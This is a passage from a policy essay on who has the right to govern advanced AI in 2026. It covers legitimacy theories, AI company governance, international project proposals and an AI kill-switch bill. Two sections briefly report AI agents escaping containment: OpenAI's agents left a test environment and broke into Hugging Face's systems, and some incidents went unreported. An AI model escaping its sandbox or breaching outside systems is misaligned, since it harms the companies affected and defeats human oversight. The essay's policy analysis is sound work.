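Ball wanted more federal law after the June controls. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written that month as he was about to join OpenAI, he called for a national version of the state laws that make developers publish their safety plans, and for expert private auditors to check that developers follow them. But he still thought people would learn how to make AI safe only through wide real-world use, and that restricting the best models to a few approved organizations would slow that learning and give more power to those who already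 have the most.

### What happened after past disasters

Mark and Scher argue that governments have historically adapted to new technologies after a catastrophe, which could be too late for advanced AI. They give three examples, and some of the details need correcting.

The first is the Federal Aviation Agency, which Congress created in 1958 after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Mark and Scher call this the deadliest aviation incident up to then, but a military transport crash in Japan in 1953 had killed 129. Congress acted only after two more fatal collisions in the spring of 1958. The government had also regulated aviation since the 1920s, so Congress was repairing an existing system.

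Another example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation in July 2010. That was nearly two years after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and nine months after unemployment peaked, not the year they give. Finally, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, did begin about two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But it was not a regulation, and it could move quickly partly because scientists had already spent years developing the technology behind some of the vaccines.

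In these cases governments acted late, but not necessarily badly. Flying, for example, became much safer in the decades after 1958. Congress's immediate responses to two of the largest shocks of this century better support Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about panic. Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman's collapse, long before it passed Dodd-Frank. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, became law less than seven weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, while the commission that investigated them reported in 2004. Congress set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date lets lawmakers correct a rule made in panic, but they may not do so.

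Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, cites the September 11 commission as a precedent for an AI commission. She argues that Congress should set one up now, without waiting for a comparable disaster.

### Preparing without deciding

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which the government would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on its ability to regulate later. Officials would recruit experts, arrange secure testing and draw up flexible legal powers, all of which take years. Winter and Bullock say this would make sense whether Aschenbrenner or Buterin is right about how to develop advanced AI.

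Preparation of this kind would have helped in June, when officials had to judge within days whether Fable was dangerous. But it is less neutral between the two architectures than Winter and Bullock suggest. A government with more experts and legal powers can more easily take central control, while the distributed defence that Buterin wants also needs air filters, sensors and secure software in millions of places. Because Winter and Bullock want to place only negligible burdens on AI companies, their plan would not stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model while the government was still preparing.

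### When can an unplanned arrangement work better?

According to Genus and Stirling, the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who influenced Collingridge, thought people could avoid the worst mistakes of central planners by making small changes and continually adjusting to one another. People who work this way can also use knowledge that planners lack. For example, a hospital's technicians know which machines they can't switch off for an update, and a program's maintainer knows which fix would break something else.

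Letting an arrangement emerge works best if people can leave one that fails them, see when something has gone wrong, and survive the failures they learn from. Ordinary software mostly meets these conditions. A company can change its AI supplier, a crash is usually obvious, and victims can recover from most cyberattacks.

A country can ban a dangerous model at home, but it can't opt out of catastrophic risks such as a pandemic that someone abroad starts with a copy of the model. People also can't easily leave an arrangement when a few companies or governments control every good alternative.

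Only some errors are visible. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, which LawAI discussed at an event in August. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Others could learn from those disclosures. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and had not said whether it told European regulators about a breach of an Australian government health portal. The legal duty to report is unclear. An attacker secretly designing a pathogen may make no visible error until he releases it.

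Survival is the hardest condition to meet, because learning by trial and error means making mistakes, and some could be fatal. Suppose a society needs 50 failures to learn how to manage a technology. If each failure has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the society, it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving all 50. If the risk per failure is one in a hundred, its chance of survival falls to about 60 per cent.

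A planned central authority may fail the same tests. People can't leave a world government, its officials can hide their mistakes, and if it becomes a tyranny, there may be no way to recover. Catastrophic risk is therefore a reason to decide some things in advance, but not in itself a reason to prefer central control.

The case for deciding early is strongest for steps that nobody can reverse and failures that people might not survive. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen is irreversible and could lead to such a failure. Governments can leave more of software security to trial and error, because users can install fixes after an attack. American policy in 2026 came close to the opposite. Its reviews depended on cyber capabilities and reportedly exempted American open-weight models.

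## Who has the right to decide?

In June 2026 Z.ai had the power to publish the weights of GLM-5.2, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the power to make Anthropic withdraw Fable. Whether either had the right to do so is a separate question. A decision is legitimate only if there is a reason for people who would have chosen differently to go along with it. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be, and their answers favour different deciders.

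### Four standards of legitimacy

Bernard Williams held that people need a government to secure order, protection, safety and trust. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he called this the first political question. Someone who terrorizes a population hasn't answered it, since they also need protection from him. Anyone who claims a right to rule must therefore justify it to each person they rule and explain how their rule differs from mere coercion. Williams called this the Basic Legitimation Demand. Not everyone has to accept the justification, but acceptance doesn't count if people believe the justification only because the ruler's own power made them believe it.

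Williams's test suits a security architecture because its rulers offer protection. An authority that prevents engineered pandemics has partly answered the first political question. If AI also means the authority no longer depends on soldiers and officials, its subjects will want to know what protects them from it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treated authority as a service. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposed a test by which a person has authority over others if following his instructions would help them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. A patient who wants to avoid dangerous drugs usually does better to accept a regulator's ban than to run her own trials. This kind of authority varies with the person and the topic. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety.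 He later added that the test applies only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. He also thought that a government needs effective power to have legitimate authority, since much of its service is getting people to act together.

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, asked who should get a vote. People can't settle this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who votes on it. A popular answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin showed that this answer is more radical than it looks, because who is affected can depend on the outcome. Suppose a country votes on whether to let a company publish a dangerous model. If it votes no, foreigners may be unaffected, but if it votes yes, some of them may die. Their right to vote would then depend on the result, which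 isn't known until the vote is over. So the vote has to go to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which in principle means nearly everyone on nearly every question. Goodin accepted this, and discussed more practical substitutes, such as making states compensate the outsiders they harm, though that would not help anyone who had been killed.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane sought a standard of legitimacy that existing international bodies could realistically meet. An institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and broadly do what it claims to do. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check its work and challenge how and to whom it is accountable. They don't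 think state consent is enough by itself, because many governments don't represent their people and weak countries often have little choice.

A company that secretly and reliably stopped every engineered virus might have authority in Raz's sense. It would fail Goodin's standard because it gave nobody a vote, and it would fail Buchanan and Keohane's because no outsider could check it.

### Could expertise give developers the right?

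Developers' best claim to decide rests on their expertise and speed. Anthropic saw the danger of Mythos Preview and withheld it before a legislature could have held hearings. If developers judge such dangers better than anyone else, people who want to be safe have a reason, in Raz's terms, to defer to them.

However, knowing what a model can do is different from knowing how much danger other people should accept. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge. In an October 2026 interview, Sam Altman said the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice. Altman excluded catastrophic risks from the trade-off, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman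 says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. The trade-off may be a good one, but an engineer has no special knowledge of how much fraud people should accept in return for a better chatbot.

Developers also have an interest in the answer, which can outweigh their greater skill at recognizing dangerous models. Suppose ten of the next hundred models are dangerous, and a developer recognizes eight of them while a less skilled regulator recognizes only six. If the developer talks itself into releasing half of those eight because a rival is about to overtake it, six dangerous models reach the public, including the two it missed. If the regulator decides instead and blocks every dangerous model it recognizes, four reach the public.

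### Who controls the developers?

Some developers reply that they have changed their governance so that profit doesn't determine their decisions. Anthropic described its arrangement in detail in October 2026, when it filed to go public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) both describe the five proposed classes of stock.

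| Class | Main holders | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees | Votes on certain specified protections |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
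| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board |

Anthropic warns that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a special share, so any four of them can outvote everyone else. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, so if only three were left, two could still outvote everyone else.

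The founders can keep this control while owning very little of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of Anthropic, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Together they would then own about 2 per cent of the company and still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

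The trust is a separate check, because it elects most of the directors. Four of its five seats were filled in October by the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Popular AI points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can appoint directors to supervise Anthropic's managers, but they don't approve individual releases.

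This may well protect safety work from investors who want quick profits, which strengthens Anthropic's claim under Raz's standard. It does much less to meet the other standards. The founders and trustees may be wise, but neither a nurse in Nairobi affected by Anthropic's decisions nor an American voter can remove them.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds its models since a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation then held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. In theory the foundation can put the company's mission ahead of its investors. But an earlier OpenAI board also had that right, and when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within days. Three of the four directors who had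 voted to remove him left the board. Anthropic's trustees might also be unable to make a decision last if the staff sided with the founders against them.

### What Amodei and Altman want

The heads of both companies say that developers shouldn't decide alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the more specific proposal in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments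 or companies.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Strict testing takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the threshold, though it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

In November, Amodei responded to a suggestion that Anthropic wanted to give AI political authority. He said that greater efficiency or safety would not make public decisions legitimate, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). The same principle counts against giving AI companies political authority, even if they are safe and efficient.

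Altman and OpenAI have given several answers to the question of who should decide. In April, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just from AI labs. In September, OpenAI called for an American-led coalition (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later, Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

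These proposals could fit together, with the labs drafting standards that a coalition adopts and the UN later extends. But the November plan doesn't specify who would make the final decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman name no initial limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. They want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide AI's bounds democratically, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

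OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and the new body has no such supervisor.

### Authority borrowed from inevitability

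James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, distrusts how AI leaders talk about responsibility. In his account in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), executives warn that superintelligence could end humanity, which makes them look indispensable as its guardians. They also say that it is coming whatever anyone does, which makes stopping them look pointless. Then they ask for money and freedom to build it before someone less careful does. O'Sullivan replies that people are bringing superintelligence closer by choosing what to fund and whom to believe, and that they could choose differently.

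Williams's standard helps explain what would be wrong if the public accepted developers' authority mainly because developers had persuaded it that there was no alternative. The developers' own influence would have produced the acceptance that is supposed to justify their authority.

O'Sullivan treats the dangers of advanced AI as hypothetical and thinks they distract from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. That part of the essay has aged badly. Four months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and by autumn an attacker was using an open model against South Korean banks. But his objection to developers' authority doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary, because developers could be right about the danger and still have no right to govern.

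The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is also partly true. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Z.ai would carry on. But the companies could halt development if they all stopped together, and a government can order every developer on its territory to stop. "Someone else will build it" is therefore at least as much an argument for common rules as for letting the most careful company go first.

O'Sullivan would give the decision to the public through measures such as publicly owned computing resources, international limits on the most dangerous research, and a requirement that developers show a system is safe before releasing it. He says less about who would act when a threat leaves only days to respond.

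### Presidents and parliaments

National executives have the best claim to make decisions during those few days. A president can act at once, see classified intelligence that no company has, and, in a democracy, draw authority from an election. Relying on the executive also doesn't require trusting the company whose product is in question.

The strongest objection is that voters can't judge what they can't see, and that an executive can use the same powers for its own ends. In Austin's account, Trump threatened frontier developers in September 2026 with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down, and their leaders signed his voluntary safety accord on September 29. The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed that his agency was investigating several of them. Days later Trump put Ferguson on the task force that manages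 the government's relations with these companies. Any one of these steps may have a good explanation, but together they give developers a reason to agree with the president whether or not he is right.

Defenders can answer that courts review executive action and that presidents face another election. This answer is strongest for temporary measures, such as the nineteen-day suspension of Fable, and weak for measures that will outlast the next election or that nobody outside the government will hear about.

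China's government can also claim to keep order, and it may protect its people from some dangers quite well. That could give it some authority in Raz's sense. Williams's standard is harder for it to meet, because when a state censors its critics, neither the state nor anyone else can tell how many citizens freely accept its justification.

Legislatures have a better claim to set lasting rules. Their members represent the opposition as well as the government, and they argue in public. They pass general laws that people can read in advance and that can be repealed later. But a legislature has this claim only if its members had to win competitive elections.

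Amodei objects that Congress is too slow. He compares it to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He thinks AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. Expertise is another problem, since few legislators could judge a test of a model's hacking ability.

But they wouldn't have to, just as members of Congress don't inspect aircraft. Congress could decide how much risk the public should bear and who answers for mistakes, then leave the testing to specialists and give developers a way to appeal. That division of labour gives technical experts the kind of authority Raz describes while leaving the choice between safety and other goods with elected representatives. It works only if the legislature makes that choice. Congress's silence in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean it chose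 to leave AI to the market, because a legislature can deadlock even when most of its members want a law.

### Foreigners without a vote

Even a perfect Congress would represent only about 4 per cent of humanity. Its decisions about AI affect many people it doesn't represent, including those at the hospital in Lyon that lost access to Fable.

The reply that every government puts its own citizens first is reasonable when an American law only stops an American company from selling something abroad. A foreigner is worse off but can still buy or build something else. The reply is much less convincing if American policy exposes him to a pathogen, or if an American project uses a decisive lead to control what his own country may do. In the last case the United States would be ruling him, and under Williams's standard it would owe him a justification, as it would any other subject. The all-affected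 principle is too broad to distinguish these cases, since all three affect him.

A coalition of democracies would include more of these people. Amodei wants democracies to share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while denying adversaries access to the AI supply chain. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He would make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside more disadvantageous, in the hope that the whole world eventually joins. Such a coalition comes closest to meeting Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of continuing consent by democratic states. Members could also watch one another, which matters if one of them elects a would-be autocrat.

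The coalition's weak point is that it would exclude most of the world's people. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, the V-Dem Institute classified countries with 72 per cent of the world's population as autocracies. That figure includes India, whose classification is disputed, but even with India, democracies would have less than half the world's population. The coalition's members would also be unequal. The United States has most of the chips, so a small ally that disliked an American rule could leave only by giving up its access to them.

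The coalition's supporters can reply that an autocrat's veto would do little for the people he rules, since he doesn't represent them. That is a fair answer to the autocrat, but it doesn't give his subjects a voice, and the coalition would still owe them an explanation for decisions that put them in danger.

### The United Nations and the veto

The UN has the widest membership, with 193 states, and its Charter lets the Security Council make decisions that bind all of them. No coalition of the willing has comparable membership or authority. If a security architecture will govern everyone, a body that nearly every state already belongs to is an obvious place to decide on it.

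The UN represents states rather than people, and it gives some states more power than others. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people. In the Security Council, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a decision. If each of the five independently supported 80 per cent of sensible proposals, only about a third would avoid a veto. Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and China or Russia could as easily block inspections of its own AI projects.

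The problem is as old as nuclear weapons. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority over the most dangerous nuclear activities, under which no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wouldn't give up its veto, and objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

Elected governments, like authoritarian ones, can block the UN, and their voters may share their reasons. When Altman and Amodei asked the UN for global cooperation on AI in September 2026, Trump rejected a global approach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

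Buchanan and Keohane's earlier article, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), suggested a way around the veto for military action against future threats. States would first have to make their case to the Security Council. If it refused, they could turn to a coalition of democracies, but an impartial body would review the action afterwards, and they would face penalties if their claims proved false. For AI, this would let a coalition act against a dangerous project, subject to the same review and penalties. It would also give the permanent members a reason to negotiate, since a veto would no longer be enough to prevent action. The scheme is least useful against China, which could treat any action over its veto as an attack.

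### What the public wants

Opinion polls cannot replace any of these bodies, but they can show whether decision-makers are acting against the wishes of the people they claim to serve. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred the rules and 9 per cent preferred speed.

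Austin cites newer American polls that point the same way, without giving their samples or full questions. In one for the Wall Street Journal, 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That result is more persuasive because the wording mentions a drawback, and people tend to support safety when it seems to have none. The quoted wording doesn't mention China, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

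These results count against leaving safety to developers and against an administration that wants to accelerate, but they don't show whom Americans would trust with the final decision. Someone who wants federal regulation might want Congress or the president to decide, and independent standards could come from a private body. Buterin's polls addressed that question more directly, but only among the people he reached on social media. A poll of Americans also doesn't show what people in Lagos want.

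### People who don't exist yet

Every body described so far could in principle consult the people alive today, but none can consult future people, whom a permanent security architecture would also govern. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, as many people will be born in the next 63 years as are alive now. If everyone affected should have a say, the people who can't be consulted could eventually outnumber those alive today many times over.

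In practice, somebody would have to speak for future people, and almost anyone could claim to. A supporter of world government could say that future people would want protection from extinction, and an opponent could say that they would want to be free. Nobody could check either claim, because future people can't be asked.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation should not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should lapse after that. Madison replied that some acts, such as winning independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly share the cost. He also feared the struggles each time the laws expired, and he thought that people who leave a law in place when they could repeal it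 have tacitly agreed to it.

Madison's last point explains how most constitutions can still be legitimate long after their authors have died. It fails once an arrangement is locked in, because people who can't repeal a law don't consent to it by living under it. An AGI that enforced its founders' constitution forever would remove the power to repeal, which for Madison was the only thing that made old laws acceptable.

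Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. A woman born in 2200 under a world government would probably never have existed under pluralism, so she can't complain that the choice made her worse off. Parfit still thought that choosing worse lives for later people could be wrong. Williams's standard avoids this problem because it doesn't require her to compare her life with another one. She can ask her rulers what justifies their power, and an answer about a crisis in the 2020s may mean little to her.

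Raz's standard leads to a similar conclusion. If authority is a service, a ruler has it only as long as he serves. Nobody in 2026 can know that one arrangement will still serve people best in 2500, so nobody can justify an authority that people could never dismiss. This counts equally against a permanent world government and against letting the first settlers of each star system keep it for ever just because defence is easy.

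It isn't always possible to avoid permanent decisions. Publishing a model's weights also binds future people, because it can't be undone, and extinction would mean there were no future people. Suppose doing nothing carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century and permanent central control cut it to 2 per cent. Even part of that reduction might justify a great deal of control. But if ten years of central control, renewable only by a fresh decision, would cut the chance to 3 per cent, making the control permanent would reduce the risk by only one more percentage point. Someone could therefore have the right to impose temporary control in an emergency without having the right to make it permanent.

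## What procedures would make the choice a deliberate one?

A parliament or coalition may have the right to choose a security architecture but never do so because nobody asks it to. Several writers have designed procedures that could put the choice before such a body. American lawmakers, the White House, France and the UN have also produced bills, agreements and appeals, but mostly about narrower questions.

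### A pause and a convention

William MacAskill has proposed an international convention that would begin when AI crossed a defined capability threshold. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would then pause frontier development for one month and bring other countries together to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion.

Tying the convention to a threshold eases Collingridge's dilemma. Delegates would know much more about advanced AI than they would today, and with luck no project would yet have a lead that made their decisions irrelevant. It would matter a lot who did the testing, because a developer that wants to continue has a reason to test its model less rigorously.

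A month's pause would set the United States back fairly little. If China is about six months behind, it would still be about five months behind when the talks ended. Every American developer would stop, so none would fall behind another, which gives them a reason to accept. The president would need clear legal power to stop them all at once. The export controls on Fable showed how contested an improvised power can be.

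A month is also very little time to write treaties. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, and the great powers had drafted much of the text the year before. Forethought thinks the convention could be feasible if countries agree quickly enough, but is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work. Delegates with thirty days would probably amend whichever draft already existed, so governments could prepare rival drafts in advance, including at least one for pluralistic security.

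### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's more detailed plan would put one international organization in charge of building AGI. He models it on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that such a project can give the United States and its allies more than the United States would get by acting alone.

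In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill suggests nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. He would prefer that a few democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. He sets no formal trigger, but wants a plan ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion.

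The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. The other founders would share 15 per cent, and countries that kept the rules would share 10 per cent. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Major decisions would include which developer gets the contract, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. They would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block the United States.

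The rule about founders may be the only real check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only governments' shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, just over two thirds. Countries outside the founding group would have little say. If every country shared the 10 per cent under MacAskill's formula, which divides half equally and half by population, India would get about 0.9 per cent. It would have to buy more to qualify for a board seat, which requires an investment of over 1 per cent.

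Members would not allow anyone outside the project to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model was not learning to meaningfully automate AI research. A hundred thousand H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take nearly ten months to reach that limit, so few organizations could break the rule, and fewer still in secret. Better training methods would weaken the limit over time, but the project could change it. Countries that refused to comply would lose all AI-related trade. Those that complied without joining would get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

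Half the compute would be in founding countries other than the United States, to stop it from seizing the project once AGI was built. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, but these are hard to design. If any one founder could use them, and each had a 5 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or in anger, the yearly chance of a shutdown would be 37 per cent. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block any shutdown.

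MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. The allies would join because the alternative might be an American AGI they had no influence over. A developer that won the contract would get training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than it could otherwise afford, but the losers would have much less reason to accept a ban on their main business.

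These bargains look most plausible if political leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is close, but MacAskill thinks they probably won't believe this. He tentatively prefers his plan to an American government project, regulated private development or a UN project, but he worries that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. He doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research.

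The plan would also require members to replace the first agreement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But an intelligence explosion might be over long before the five years were up. Amendments would count as major decisions, so the United States could block any revision it disliked.

### Shares in place of seats

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests an alternative that would not require a new international organization. It would leave AGI to one or more companies with shares that people, funds and governments all over the world could buy. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products or halt more advanced development. It would promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom calls the model "basically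 the status quo", or more precisely an ideal that the status quo imperfectly approximates. He isn't very confident in the model.

He thinks companies and governments would accept the plan because it mostly uses existing laws and institutions. Influential people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. A rival such as China could invest in the leading company and might then be a little less eager to race it.

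Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He suggests that worldwide share ownership might have a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

But this comparison is mainly about who owns the wealth, and control can be much more concentrated. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes and the others carried one each, the owners of that thousandth would have just over half the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed, but Anthropic's current share structure gives its founders 50.1 per cent of most votes. Foreign shareholders would also remain subject to American law. If a Japanese pension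 fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June 2026, the fund's staff would still have lost access to Fable.

Open global investment also sets no point at which anyone chooses between centralized and pluralistic security. Nobody convenes a meeting to decide, no event triggers one, and shareholders elect directors but don't vote on the choice itself. Bostrom is neutral even on whether there should be one AGI company or several, which is a large part of that choice. If there were only one, governments might waive antitrust law for it and keep advanced chips from its competitors.

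### A citizens' assembly for the world

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang call for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and developers. Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery, and the members hear from experts and debate before voting. In a thousand-member assembly proportional to the world's population, about 40 members would be American and about 170 Chinese.

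On September 12, Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already urged Washington to back an international slowdown. But Landemore and Tang, who wrote soon after Amodei's call, think that developers can't simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would pull ahead.

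The situation has been compared to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any one of them could leave to catch a hare, but the stag would then escape. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of six developers, that racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and that slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A developer should slow down only if it thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that all five others will too. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 83 per cent sure of each one. Modest doubts about each competitor can therefore lead all six to race, even though they would all prefer a shared slowdown.

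Inspectors could reduce those doubts, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who work for the developers and apply the developers' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They want a witness that every side finds credible.

Their argument doesn't work if someone prefers winning alone to slowing down together. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 12, a developer should race even if it were certain the others would keep their word. A government that expects superintelligence to decide wars may see the choice that way. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

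A global assembly would come closer than any government to giving everyone affected a say, but it would have no chips, police or courts. Chinese members might also be afraid to vote against their government's wishes. Governments and developers would therefore accept an advisory assembly more easily than a binding one. Advice can be effective when a parliament and an electorate can act on it, as they could in Ireland. After a citizens' assembly there recommended legalizing abortion, the country held a referendum in 2018, and about two thirds of voters agreed. The world as a whole has no parliament or electorate.

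Landemore and Tang are mainly concerned with the pace of AI development. An assembly could also compare security architectures, and its members would have no companies or offices to protect.

### What Congress is considering

American legislators have proposed narrower measures. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend.

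The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company offering such a system to others would be covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every three and a half hours.

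Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but the bill would not have covered that incident. The break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

The bill could also affect the choice of architecture. A developer can't shut down a model once other people have copies of its weights, so a strict reading of the shutdown duty would stop covered companies from publishing weights. But a company that gives a model away may never earn $500 million from it, and so may not be covered. Unless members of Congress discuss this, they could restrict or favour open-weight models without meaning to.

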